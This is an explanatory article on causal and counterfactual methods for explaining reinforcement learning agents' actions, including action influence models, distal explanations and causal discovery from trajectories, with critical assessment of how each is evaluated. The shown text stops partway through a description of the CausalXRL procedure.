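# Causal and counterfactual explanations of what reinforcement learning agents do over time

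## What does it mean to explain an agent's action causally or counterfactually?

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, and people can't tell from its many parameters why the agent did one thing and not another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on this problem and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action.

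Two competing families of methods explain an agent's single actions and sequences of actions. Causal methods explain an action through its causes and effects, while counterfactual methods compare it with something that did not happen. Both use terms from the theory of causal inference, where "counterfactual" has a narrower meaning than in much of the explanation literature.

### States, actions and trajectories

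Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an agent moving around a grid of coloured keys and locks. The agent has to pick up a key, walk to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty.

The state is the agent's situation at one moment, including where it stands, which key it holds, and where the locks and the ice are. An action is one move, such as a step to the right. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later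 rewards count for less. The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If γ is 0.9 and opening a lock gives a reward of 10, opening it two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return.

"Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If the policy also reads only the present state, the past can affect the present action only through that state. The blue key matters at step 20 because holding it is part of the state at that step, and the agent holds it because of what it did at step 8. An explanation that cites only the present state may include everything the policy uses and still leave out what a person wanted to know.

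Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a user who asks why an agent moved right. One good answer is that the agent had picked up the blue key earlier. Another is that the blue lock, many steps away, lies in that direction. A third is that the agent's objectives give speed more weight than safety, so it crosses the ice. Explanation methods designed for image classifiers, where one input yields one output, cannot give the first two answers.

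### Structural causal models

A structural causal model specifies how each quantity of interest gets its value. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take the definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has internal variables and noise terms, which represent all relevant factors outside the model. Each internal variable has an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise. The last component is a probability distribution over the noise terms. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine everything else, so the noise is the only source of randomness.

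A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a causal chain, in which one arrow runs from eating fruit to vitamin C intake and another from vitamin C intake to scurvy. No arrow runs directly from fruit to scurvy because fruit protects sailors only through the vitamin. A confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For example, a patient's wealth may affect both the treatment and the recovery.

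A Markov decision process becomes a structural causal model when every time step gets its own copy of the variables:

- Aₜ = π(Sₜ, Vₜ)
- Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)
- Rₜ = r(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ)

The action A depends on the policy π, the state S and any randomness V in the agent's choice. The next state and the reward R depend on the present state, the action and the environment's noise U, which on the grid includes whether the ice gives way at that step. The same pattern of arrows repeats along the whole trajectory, always pointing forward in time. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, showed that the agent's interaction with its environment can always be written as equations of this kind, even when the agent sees only part of the state. The policy is one of these equations, so running a different policy means replacing that equation and keeping the others.

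### Observing, intervening and reasoning counterfactually

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, and use the example of a clinic to show that the three can give different numbers. The only noise term is the patient's age, scaled to run from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 cures patients younger than 0.4, and treatment 1 cures those younger than a lower cut-off, say 0.2.

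In the records, none of the patients who received treatment 0 recovered, because they were all old, while a quarter of those who received treatment 1 did. But if everybody were given treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everybody were given treatment 1. The records rank the treatments in the wrong order because age is a confounder. In causal theory, the intervention of giving everybody treatment 0 is written do(X = 0). It replaces the doctors' equation with X = 0 and keeps every other equation.

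The counterfactual question is whether treatment 0 would have worked for a particular patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. This patient's age must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and treatment 0 helps only below 0.4, so the chance is one in three. This differs from the recovery rate for treatment 0, which is 0% in the records and 40% under the intervention.

The difference between what recorded data show and what an intervention would do matters for agents too, chiefly when the data come from another decision-maker. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who sense that a case is severe and treat it aggressively, which makes a helpful treatment look harmful in the data. If an agent acts on the recorded state alone, its own choices don't create this problem, because no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome.

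Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the general recipe for a counterfactual, and treat it as the definition of one:

1. Abduction: recover the noise, by keeping only those values that fit what happened.
2. Action: change the variable in question, by the same surgery on the equations as in an intervention.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the recovered noise.

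When the noise is simply added to an equation, the first step, abduction, recovers it by subtracting the value that the equation gives without noise from the observed value, as *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) does. More often, several noise values fit the evidence, so the answer is a probability. In Hardt and Recht's example, a driver stuck in a jam wonders about the other road. Knowing about the jam lowers the chance that the other road is clear from 1/4 to 1/6, because the jam makes it more likely that traffic is bad everywhere that day. The recipe can also answer the two simpler kinds of question, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out. It answers questions about observation when the action step is left out, and questions about intervention when abduction is left out.

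In a random environment, the probabilities in a Markov decision process don't always settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the ice gives way 5% of the time, and the agent has just incurred the penalty on one icy square. Would it have incurred the penalty on the icy square beside it? It certainly would have if a single random draw per step decides for all the ice, but the chance is 5% if each square has its own draw. The two models agree on every probability in the Markov decision process, and no record of the agent's steps could show which is correct.

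Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that transition probabilities are enough to predict future states and design a policy, but do not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They therefore add an assumption about the form of the noise. Any counterfactual about a random environment needs either such an assumption or access to the random draws themselves.

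### The two families

A causal explanation gives the chain of causes and effects that an action belongs to. In the grid example, moving right brought the agent to the blue lock, which it could open, and opening it earned the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) derives such chains from an action influence model, a structural causal model with separate equations for each action.

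One kind of counterfactual explanation gives a counterfactual state, a changed situation in which the policy would have picked another action. For example, the agent would have gone left if it had been holding the red key. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods this way and says the changed state should be similar to the real one. The other kind gives a counterfactual trajectory, the course events would have taken after a different action. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which presents a system that uses language models to explain agents, contrasts future states and rewards in this way.

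Causal and counterfactual explanations can come from the same equations. Madumal and colleagues, for example, use one model to answer both "why?" and "why not?" questions. The two families differ in what a method has to compute and what the user sees. A causal method needs a correct causal graph and shows the user a path through it. A search for a counterfactual state needs no causal graph. It looks for a nearby state, runs the policy on it, and shows the user what changed. A method that produces a counterfactual trajectory has to predict consequences, and it shows the user two courses of events side by side.

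Many explanations called "counterfactual" would not meet Hardt and Recht's definition. The search for a counterfactual state changes the policy's input and reads off the output, without recovering any noise. A simulated alternative future with fresh random draws is an intervention. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) makes this distinction for driving. A true counterfactual describes how another manoeuvre would have turned out with the other road users moving as they did, whereas a direct prediction uses only the earlier history and the new manoeuvre. The looser usage is harmless as long as nobody mistakes a new forecast for a claim about what would have happened in this particular run.

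### Environment or policy, backward or forward

It is useful to ask whether a method from either family describes the environment or the policy. For example, the fact that moving right leads to the lock, and the lock to the reward, is about the environment, and would hold even if the agent moved right by accident. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues altered the screen of an Atari game by adding pixels that revealed an expert's likely move. The agent learned to rely on those pixels and played well. An explanation of where its moves led would have seemed sensible but missed its reliance on the pixels.

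Madumal and colleagues state that they model the environment, using equations that approximate how actions affect it. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) aim to model the policy instead. They fit a causal graph to recorded play and offer it as a surrogate model of the policy's behaviour, without claiming to recover the agent's internal reasoning. But their graph also captures some of the environment. In their strategy game, the variables are counts of units on both sides, and an arrow from barracks to the soldiers they produce reflects the rules of the game as much as the policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) gets closer to the decision, with a causal model of the computation that solves for the policy.

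It also pays to ask which way a method looks in time. The toy grid has examples of each combination:

| Answer to "why did it move right?" | Family | Mainly describes | Direction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picked up the blue key earlier | Causal | How the present state came about, and the policy's response to it | Backward |
| Moving right leads to the lock, and the lock to the reward | Causal | Environment | Forward |
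| With the red key it would have gone left | Counterfactual state | Policy | The present moment |
| Had it gone round the ice, it would have arrived later | Counterfactual trajectory | Environment, plus the policy for every later step | Forward |

The last row needs both because the agent keeps acting after the changed step, and its later actions depend on the states it would then have reached.

### Fidelity and task prediction

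Researchers usually test explanations in two ways. One is fidelity, which is how closely an explanation or surrogate model matches what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues measured it by predicting each action from its direct causes in their graph and comparing the prediction with the agent's real action. On MicroRTS-Lite, a small strategy game, their predictions were right 86.0% of the time, against 80.3% for a decision tree with no causal content. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94.1% against 91.4%. High fidelity is weak evidence that the graph's causal arrows are right, because a model can also predict an action accurately from something that merely accompanies its cause.

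In task prediction, a person or a model has to say what the agent will do next. Madumal and colleagues reason that a model too inaccurate to predict the agent will not help the person who receives its explanations. They ran the test by computer and with 120 people, who watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, read explanations and then made predictions. With people, the test measures what they took from an explanation, and a false but persuasive explanation could still help them guess. In the computer version, a model of the environment does not by itself predict any action, so Madumal and colleagues had to add a rule that turns predicted effects into a predicted action. The score depends on that rule as well as on the model.

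How to check a counterfactual explanation depends on whether it presents a state or a trajectory. Anyone with access to the policy can check a counterfactual state by running the policy on it, but this doesn't show whether the agent could ever reach that state. A counterfactual trajectory is harder to check because its events never happened. Deng and colleagues note that collecting counterfactual data is generally impossible in reality. The exception is a simulator that can replay the same random draws with a different action.

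## How does a causal graph explain an action by what it leads to?

Causal explanations that look forward in time began with the action influence model, which Madumal and colleagues presented in 2020. The method draws a causal graph of the agent's environment and explains an action by the path of arrows from that action to a reward. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) still lists this method first among causal methods for explaining sequential decisions.

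The running example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which a player constructs buildings, trains soldiers and tries to destroy the enemy's base. The agent's four actions are to build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit and attack. Nine variables describe the situation, including how many workers, supply depots, barracks and units the agent has, and how many enemy units and buildings have been destroyed.

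### Arrows that belong to actions

A variable in an action influence model has one equation for each action that affects it, and every arrow carries the label of an action. Madumal and colleagues write F with the subscript X.A for the equation that gives the effect on variable X of taking action A. Slightly simplified, their StarCraft II graph has these arrows:

- Build a supply depot: workers → supply depots
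- Build barracks: workers → barracks
- Train a unit: supply depots → units, and barracks → units
- Attack: units → destroyed enemy units, and units → destroyed enemy buildings

The number of units depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains a unit. If the equation is linear, it has the form

units = w₀ + w₁ × depots + w₂ × barracks

and its weights apply to that action alone. Variables with no outgoing arrows count as reward variables, which here means the destroyed units and buildings.

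*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes the construction as a set of structural causal models, one for each action. Its example is a vacuum cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt in a world of two squares. The vacuum's position affects which square ends up clean when it sucks but makes no difference to the dirt when it moves left, so the model for moving left has no arrow from position to dirt. A single graph with the action as one more variable would have to keep that arrow for every action. But with separate models, the number of equations grows with the number of actions, the data have to be split between the models, and an infinite range of actions can't be handled.

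People draw the arrows in the causal graph, and regression fits the equations that go with them. During the agent's training, the method stores each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and later fits the equations to random batches of these records. A record in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation for depots under that action. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks for the equations. Linear regression was adequate in most cases, and in StarCraft II it took 0.14 seconds to fit, against 3.3 seconds for the neural networks. The equations only need to be good enough for explanation. Madumal and colleagues argue that the directions of the arrows are much easier to write down by hand than the full behaviour of the environment, and can then be tested against the recorded data.

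Splitting the data by action causes problems especially for "why not?" questions. Each action's equation is fitted only to steps where the agent took that action, and a trained agent rarely takes an action when it would be a bad idea. Early exploration supplies some examples, but people tend to ask "why not?" about the situations for which the equation has the least data.

### From the action to the reward

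A complete explanation consists of every variable on the causal chain, from the first one the action changes to the reward variables, with their values. For building a supply depot, the chain runs from depots to units, and from units to destroyed enemy units and buildings.

Such a list would overwhelm the reader on a large graph, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the action's first effect, the immediate causes of the reward, and the reward variables. They rely on a finding by the psychologists McClure and Hilton that people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. A reward is only a number, so the variables directly before it represent the goal, and the first effect gives the immediate reason for acting. An unbranched chain of ten variables would shrink to three. In the StarCraft II graph, the explanation omits nothing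 because only one variable lies between the depots and the rewards.

The definition of an answer to "why?" fixes every variable at its value in the current state. The learned equations therefore play no part, and anyone who had the graph and the state could write the same answer. How good that answer is depends on whoever drew the graph.

The chain also includes arrows that belong to other actions. More depots lead to more units only if the agent then trains some, and units destroy buildings only if the agent attacks. The explanation includes the variables but omits these later actions, and the model doesn't guarantee that the agent will take them.

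### "Why not build barracks?"

The method needs the equations when a user asks why the agent did not do something else. It takes the minimally complete explanation of the real action and constructs another for the alternative, keeping the variables that come before the action at their present values and using the equations to compute the ones that come after. It then shows the user only the variables that differ, along with the rewards that the real action leads to. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that the causal model replaces the more direct approach of running the alternative in the environment.

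In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. In the causal chain, barracks lead to units, which lead to destroyed enemy units and buildings. Building a supply depot leads to the same rewards, so the rewards cannot explain the choice. Madumal and colleagues describe the "optimal" conditions for choosing barracks as the same state but with 3 depots instead of 1. The agent therefore built a depot because it had too few, and would have built barracks if it had three.

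A template turns this into a sentence for the user, leaving out the numbers 1 and 3. The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives more supply depots, and the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings.

The 3 does not clearly follow from the definition. Only the variables that come after barracks on the graph should change, and depots do not come after barracks. Madumal and colleagues say that the explanation requires the optimal or maximum value of the depot variable at that moment, but they don't show the calculation. The 3 makes more sense as a target for the number of depots than as a consequence of building barracks.

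The method also skips the abduction step of a true counterfactual. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that fixing every variable at its observed value makes the noise terms irrelevant. The equations then produce a forecast without noise, so the researchers claim only to reason "approximately" about counterfactuals.

### Predicting the next action

In the computer version of task prediction, Madumal and colleagues turn the predicted variables into a predicted action with this rule:

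1. Put the current state into every equation, and predict the next value of each variable under each action.
2. Take the absolute difference between each prediction and the variable's current value.
3. Predict the action that belongs to the equation with the largest difference.

They reason that because the agent tries to follow the optimal policy, it will take the action with the biggest impact. They call this an approximation, but it is a strange one because it uses neither the policy nor the reward. Because the rule measures impact as an absolute difference, a large loss counts as much as a large gain. The published algorithm also has no step that puts the variables on a common scale. Suppose that building a depot would add one depot, while attacking would reduce the army's health by 40 points. The rule would predict an attack, even if attacking were a bad choice.

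With linear equations, the model was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. In the other five domains, all standard benchmarks, the best accuracy ranged from 86.0% in CartPole down to 56.9% in BipedalWalker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, such as how hard to drive a joint, and Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle these accurately.

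The percentages are not directly comparable because the number of actions differs. CartPole has two, so a random guess would be right half the time. Taxi has six, so a random guess would be right about 17% of the time, compared with the best score of 74.2%. Always guessing the agent's most frequent action would be a tougher baseline, but the published results don't include it, so it's unclear how much of the 94.7% comes from the causal equations.

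Madumal and colleagues conclude that the model performed reasonably well and could be useful for explanations. But answers to "why?" questions do not use the equations, so the score does not apply to them.

### A good idea or the agent's reason?

In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection to their own earlier model: its equations describe the environment, so they can show why an action is a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

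In the StarCraft II graph, every action eventually leads to the rewards, so one can explain anything the agent does, including its mistakes, in a way that makes it look like a good choice.

One way round the objection is to model the computation that produces the policy. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* does this for agents whose policy comes from solving a Markov decision process. Its variables include the reward for each transition, the transition probabilities and the value V of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there. The equation for the value is

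V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where T is the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and R is the reward for that move. A last layer of variables records which action the policy picks. A cause of the choice is then, roughly, a smallest set of these variables that made the difference to it. On the grid with the ice, the answer might be that the penalty for ice is too small to justify the detour. That is a reason for the choice, since changing the penalty would change the policy. The approach fits planners best. An agent that learns by trial and error has no table of transition probabilities to look up, and for such agents the paper offers only approximations.

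### Adding a model of the policy

The fix in the distal explanations paper keeps the causal graph but replaces the equations with a surrogate model of the policy. This is a decision tree, trained on the agent's recorded states to predict the action it took in each. Every branching point compares one variable with a threshold, and every leaf is an action. Madumal and colleagues keep the tree readable by giving it no more leaves than the agent has actions. With the four actions in StarCraft II, the tree has at most four leaves and three comparisons.

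In their example, the path to "build a supply depot" has two comparisons. The agent must have at most five units and more than two barracks. The causal chain for the same action, as before, runs from depots through units to the rewards. The method takes the overlap between the path and the intermediate variables of the chain, which here is the number of units, and adds the reward variables. The variable that remains is one that the tree uses to pick the action and that the action also influences. (In one passage the paper gives barracks as the overlap, but barracks are not on the depot's chain.)

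The overlap makes the explanation shorter, but it can leave out a real reason. According to the tree, the agent builds a depot partly because it already has more than two barracks. Building a depot does not affect the number of barracks, so the answer to "why?" omits this condition.

When the user asks "why not build barracks?", the method goes through the comparisons on the tree's path, starting with the one nearest the leaf. For each comparison, it moves the variable 0.01 past the threshold and checks which action the tree now predicts. In the example, the agent has 3 barracks. With 1.99, the tree predicts that the agent would build barracks. Since barracks are on the causal chain for that action, the explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99. In whole buildings, this means the agent would have built barracks if it had fewer of them.

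This is a counterfactual state, so the repaired causal method answers "why not?" questions the way counterfactual methods do. In the earlier example, the reason for not building barracks was that there were too few depots, while here it is that there are enough barracks. The two answers don't contradict each other, because they start from different game states, but only the later one comes from a model of what the agent does. The method tests the changed state only on the tree, not on the agent's policy, so the explanation is wrong about the agent where the two disagree.

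The prediction scores show how often they disagree on ordinary states. The table gives the percentage of actions that each model predicted correctly. For the action influence model, it uses the best of the three forms of equation.

| Domain | Number of actions | Action influence model | Small policy tree | Unrestricted policy tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
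| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | continuous | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The small tree scores higher than the equations in every domain, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar and by less than one in LunarLander. This is unsurprising, because the tree learns to predict actions directly, whereas the equations learn to predict variables and then need the makeshift rule. The tree's score doesn't depend on the causal graph, so the gain is evidence for modelling the policy rather than for causal explanation.

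In the cut-down StarCraft II game, a decision tree with three comparisons correctly predicts 97.4% of the agent's actions. The game evidently needs only a very simple policy, which may also be why the odd prediction rule worked so well there. Removing the limit on the number of leaves lowers accuracy to 86.0%, probably because the larger tree fits noise in the recorded data. In BipedalWalker, the small tree gets nearly a third of the agent's actions wrong, so "why not?" answers based on it are not very reliable there.

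### The later action that the present one enables

The tree bases the explanation on the agent's choice in the current state, but some actions make sense only because of what the agent will do afterwards. The psychologists Hilton and McClure call it an "opportunity chain" when A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on the road, the water allows ice to form the next day, and the ice causes an accident. Similarly, an agent in StarCraft II must build barracks before it can train marines, the game's basic soldiers.

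Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of StarCraft II play from 30 people to see whether people explain agents this way. References to future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and the features of the situation. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks."

A distal explanation adds such a later action, the distal action, to the contrast between the real and the counterfactual values. Madumal and colleagues define it as the action that depends most on the agent taking the present one. If the rules of the environment were available, a program could look up which actions are preconditions for others. Their agents learn without those rules, so the researchers train a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, with a single hidden layer of ten units.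 The network takes a sequence of the agent's past states and actions and predicts a later action and the expected total reward.

The network predicts the later action, and the causal graph only filters that prediction. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it lies on the causal chain of the present action. The network learns which actions tend to follow the present one in the recorded play, but an action can follow another without being enabled by it. If an agent habitually attacked after training a marine, the network would learn to predict the attack even if the extra marine made no difference to it.

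The printed example has this problem. The agent trains a marine, and the user asks why it did not build barracks. The explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, so training a marine is more desirable because it enables an attack that will destroy more units and buildings. But the agent already has ten units and could presumably attack with those, so the marine might make an attack more likely to succeed without being what enables it. It is also unclear where the 18 comes from, since the method contrasts the values 10 and 5 here.

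Madumal and colleagues report no accuracy for the network's predictions. The 97.4% and 68.0% in the table measure how well the tree predicts the agent's next action, not how often the agent goes on to take the later action that the explanation predicts. That would be easy to check in recorded play, where one can see whether the later action follows. Showing that the present action enabled the later one would require a further test, such as replaying the game without the present action. Their study with 90 people tested whether the explanations helped users, so it could not establish how often the later action follows or whether the present action enables it.

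### The cost of drawing the graph by hand

Distal explanations still need a causal graph that accurately represents the problem. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs for the StarCraft II scenarios and the five benchmarks themselves, and they acknowledge that this may become infeasible in larger domains. The cut-down game has only nine variables, so a person can check every arrow. A wrong arrow would do more damage than an error in most surrogate models, because the graph determines which variables can appear in an explanation.

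Zhang and colleagues doubt that tying arrows to actions works in strategy games with many units, even with a correct graph. Units in these games have fixed abilities, and attacking units can do little except attack. An arrow from them to the enemy's base is therefore present whenever they are destroying it, and a viewer learns little from it beyond what watching the game would show. Many units also act at once on both sides, so it is unclear which single action an arrow between two strategic quantities should belong to. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the action labels. Yu and colleagues keep a version of the labels, but derive the arrows from the agent's recorded steps instead of asking an expert to draw them.

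## How can the causal graph be learned from recorded trajectories?

A person can draw a causal graph only for an environment they already understand. Causal discovery instead infers the arrows from data. Agents produce plenty of it, because every step of a trajectory records the state, the action and what happened next.

Causal discovery is difficult because different graphs can fit the same data. Suppose A, B and C are all correlated, but A gives no further information about C once B is known. The arrows could run from A through B to C, from C through B to A, or from B to both A and C. In *Learning by Doing*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this ambiguity as a weakness of two of the main types of discovery method. Trajectories remove much of the ambiguity because the next step cannot influence the present one. Any arrow between the two steps must point forward in time, so a method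 only has to determine whether the arrow exists.

### One test for each arrow

Yu and colleagues use this in their causal world model. Its inputs are the present state variables and the action, and its outputs are the next state variables and any other outcomes, such as a crash. Arrows run only from inputs to outputs, and one rule decides each of them:

Draw an arrow from input uᵢ to output vⱼ if and only if the two are still statistically dependent given all the other inputs.

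The main example is Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as it can. The state has six variables: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available and the game time. The graph has an arrow from the number of barracks to the number of marines at the next step if knowing the number of barracks improves a prediction that already uses the other five variables and the action.

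The test has to control for the other inputs because the agent's behaviour can make variables correlate even when neither causes the other. Suppose an agent builds most of its depots late in the game. Game time then correlates with increases in the number of depots but doesn't cause them. Once the action and the current number of depots are known, game time adds no information about the next number of depots, so under the rule the graph has no arrow from game time to depots.

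Yu and colleagues prove that the rule finds the true arrows under two assumptions. First, the outputs must be independent of each other given the inputs. Second, the data must be "faithful" to the graph, which means that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than a coincidence, such as two effects that cancel exactly. The rule should then find the same arrows whichever policy collected the data.

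The second assumption fails if a policy always takes the same action in the same state. The action then adds no information beyond the state, so the rule would find no arrow from the action to anything. To explain an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 steps from its policy with added noise, which avoids this particular failure.

Build-Marine may violate the first assumption. The agent can gain several depots in one step, and the money it has left depends on how many it gains. Unless the inputs fully determine that number, the depot count and the remaining money are linked within the step, and the graph has no arrow to represent that link.

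### Arrows that depend on the action

An action influence model, with its separate equations for each action, would need a separate round of discovery on each action's share of the data. Yu and colleagues instead learn one graph for all actions, and then fit a neural network for each output that can rely on different inputs under different actions. It does this through attention, a way of computing how much weight each input gets:

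1. The network turns each state variable that has an arrow to the output into a vector, called its contribution.
2. It turns the action into another vector, the query q.
3. Each state variable has a learned key vector k. The better the key matches the query, the more weight the variable gets.
4. The network adds up the weighted contributions and turns the sum into a probability distribution for the output's next value.

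The weight of state variable i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q))

where the sum runs over all state variables with an arrow to this output. The 1 in the denominator stands for the action's own contribution, so all the weights together add up to 1. Under a given action, a variable keeps its arrow only if its weight is above a chosen threshold. The method can also handle continuous actions, because the network can compute a query for any setting of a throttle.

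Since the keys don't change after training, the weights depend on the action but not on the state. The action of training a marine therefore has the same arrows whether the agent has many resources or few. The weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, because each one multiplies a contribution that can be large or small. A variable with a low weight could still change the prediction a great deal.

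### From a depot to a marine

To explain an action, the method lines up copies of the graph, one for each time step. It uses the later steps if they were recorded, and otherwise simulates the most likely course of events with the world model and the policy. Each copy includes only the arrows that belong to the action at that step. For the action being explained, the method also leaves out arrows to variables that the action cannot affect. It then keeps all the paths from the present state to the rewards.

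The agent's later actions affect the explanation because they determine which arrows exist at each step. Madumal and colleagues drew their chains by hand and assumed that the agent would go on to train units and attack.

In the Build-Marine example, the agent builds supply depots. The full explanation lists these changes, along with some later changes in money:

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| At once | Supply depots rise from 7 to 11, and money falls from 505 to 330 |
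| After 2 steps | Barracks rise from 1 to 3 |
| After 3 steps | Barracks rise from 3 to 6 |
| After 4 steps | Marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

The short version keeps only the last row. The agent builds depots because this eventually raises the number of marines from 0 to 6.

Yu and colleagues say that the agent builds depots to gain permission to build barracks and to provide enough supplies for marines. The game does require at least one depot before a player can build barracks, and the number of depots limits how many units a player can have. But this agent already had seven depots, so it had permission, and nothing in the chain shows that six marines needed eleven depots instead of seven. The arrows show that depots can influence barracks and marines, but finding out whether the four extra depots made any difference requires a comparison.

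The method answers a "why not?" question by replacing the action, simulating the same number of steps again and comparing the two chains. Yu and colleagues describe this procedure but don't apply it to the depots.

The learned graph also lacks an arrow from workers to money, although workers gather the minerals that bring in the money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, because the agent built extra workers too rarely for the data to reveal the effect. In Build-Marine, the error could sustain itself because the policy learns partly from steps that the world model simulates. Without the arrow, extra workers in the simulation cost money and bring in none, so the policy has little reason to build them and the new data contain no more evidence of the effect.

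An event that is rare in the data can lack arrows whether or not the policy aims for it, so a missing arrow is easy to misread as a fact about the agent. In the landing task, the method found no causes for whether the spacecraft was at rest. Yu and colleagues say that the policy provided too few opportunities to discover them, but they also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the policy. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and the task rewards the agent for coming to rest.

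### How many of the arrows are right?

Yu and colleagues wrote a small artificial environment, whose equations they knew, to measure accuracy. It has five state variables and four actions. Some of the variables rise together without influencing each other. For example, one grows by about 1 at every step, and another grows by 5, 10 or 20, depending on the action.

Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action. The figure was 90.0% for attention alone, where the graph contained every possible arrow and only the attention weights could remove the false ones.

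In the published equations, five variables at one step and five at the next allow 25 arrows for each action, or 100 in total, but only 26 exist. If the score counts every possible arrow equally, a method that drew no arrows would score 74%, and the advantage over separate graphs is about two arrows in a hundred. The environment has no hidden variables, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when an important variable is missing from the data.

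In Build-Marine, using attention alone produced a false causal explanation. Without the discovered graph, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots after the agent builds some. The resulting explanation was that the number of depots becomes 4 because the game time is 140. Game time predicts the number of depots because the agent always builds more as the game goes on, but it doesn't cause the number to change. In the discovered graph, time influences only itself.

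The number of arrows also depends on η, the threshold of the independence test, but the paper's two remarks about this contradict each other. According to the first, a smaller threshold gives a sparser graph, and according to the second, it gives a denser and more accurate one. The theorem in Appendix C supports the first remark. Its proof starts from the fact that the arrows found with a smaller threshold are a subset of those found with a larger one, and shows that predictions from this subset cannot be better on average. The second remark is therefore wrong, since lowering η gives fewer arrows and does not improve average accuracy.

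For the landing task with continuous controls, Yu and colleagues set the threshold η to 0.05 for explanations and to 0.4 for training a policy with the model. The lower threshold gives a sparser graph, so a reader of the explanation cannot tell which arrows the higher threshold would have added.

Still, in four environments, policies trained with the help of the sparse causal model did almost as well as those trained with densely connected models. This is good evidence that the graph keeps most of what matters for the task, but the missing arrow from workers to money shows that a useful model can still get a basic rule of the game wrong.

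### Estimating effects instead of testing for independence

Zhang and colleagues begin with features that experts choose. In MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, the raw state is a 16 × 16 grid with 27 numbers for each square, or 6,912 numbers. The experts replace these with counts, such as how many barracks the agent has or how many workers the enemy has. The game's units include Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and Heavy units, which do more damage but only to adjacent squares.

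Their method, CausalXRL, then treats every ordered pair of features as a small observational study, like a medical study without random assignment. One feature is the treatment, the next change in the other is the outcome, and the remaining features are background conditions to adjust for. For a possible arrow from feature j to feature i, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute how much feature i changes from each record to the next.
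2. Fit a model that predicts this change from feature j and the background features.
3. Predict the change with feature j at its average and again with j one standard deviation higher, keeping the background the same. The difference is the estimated effect.
4. Draw the arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

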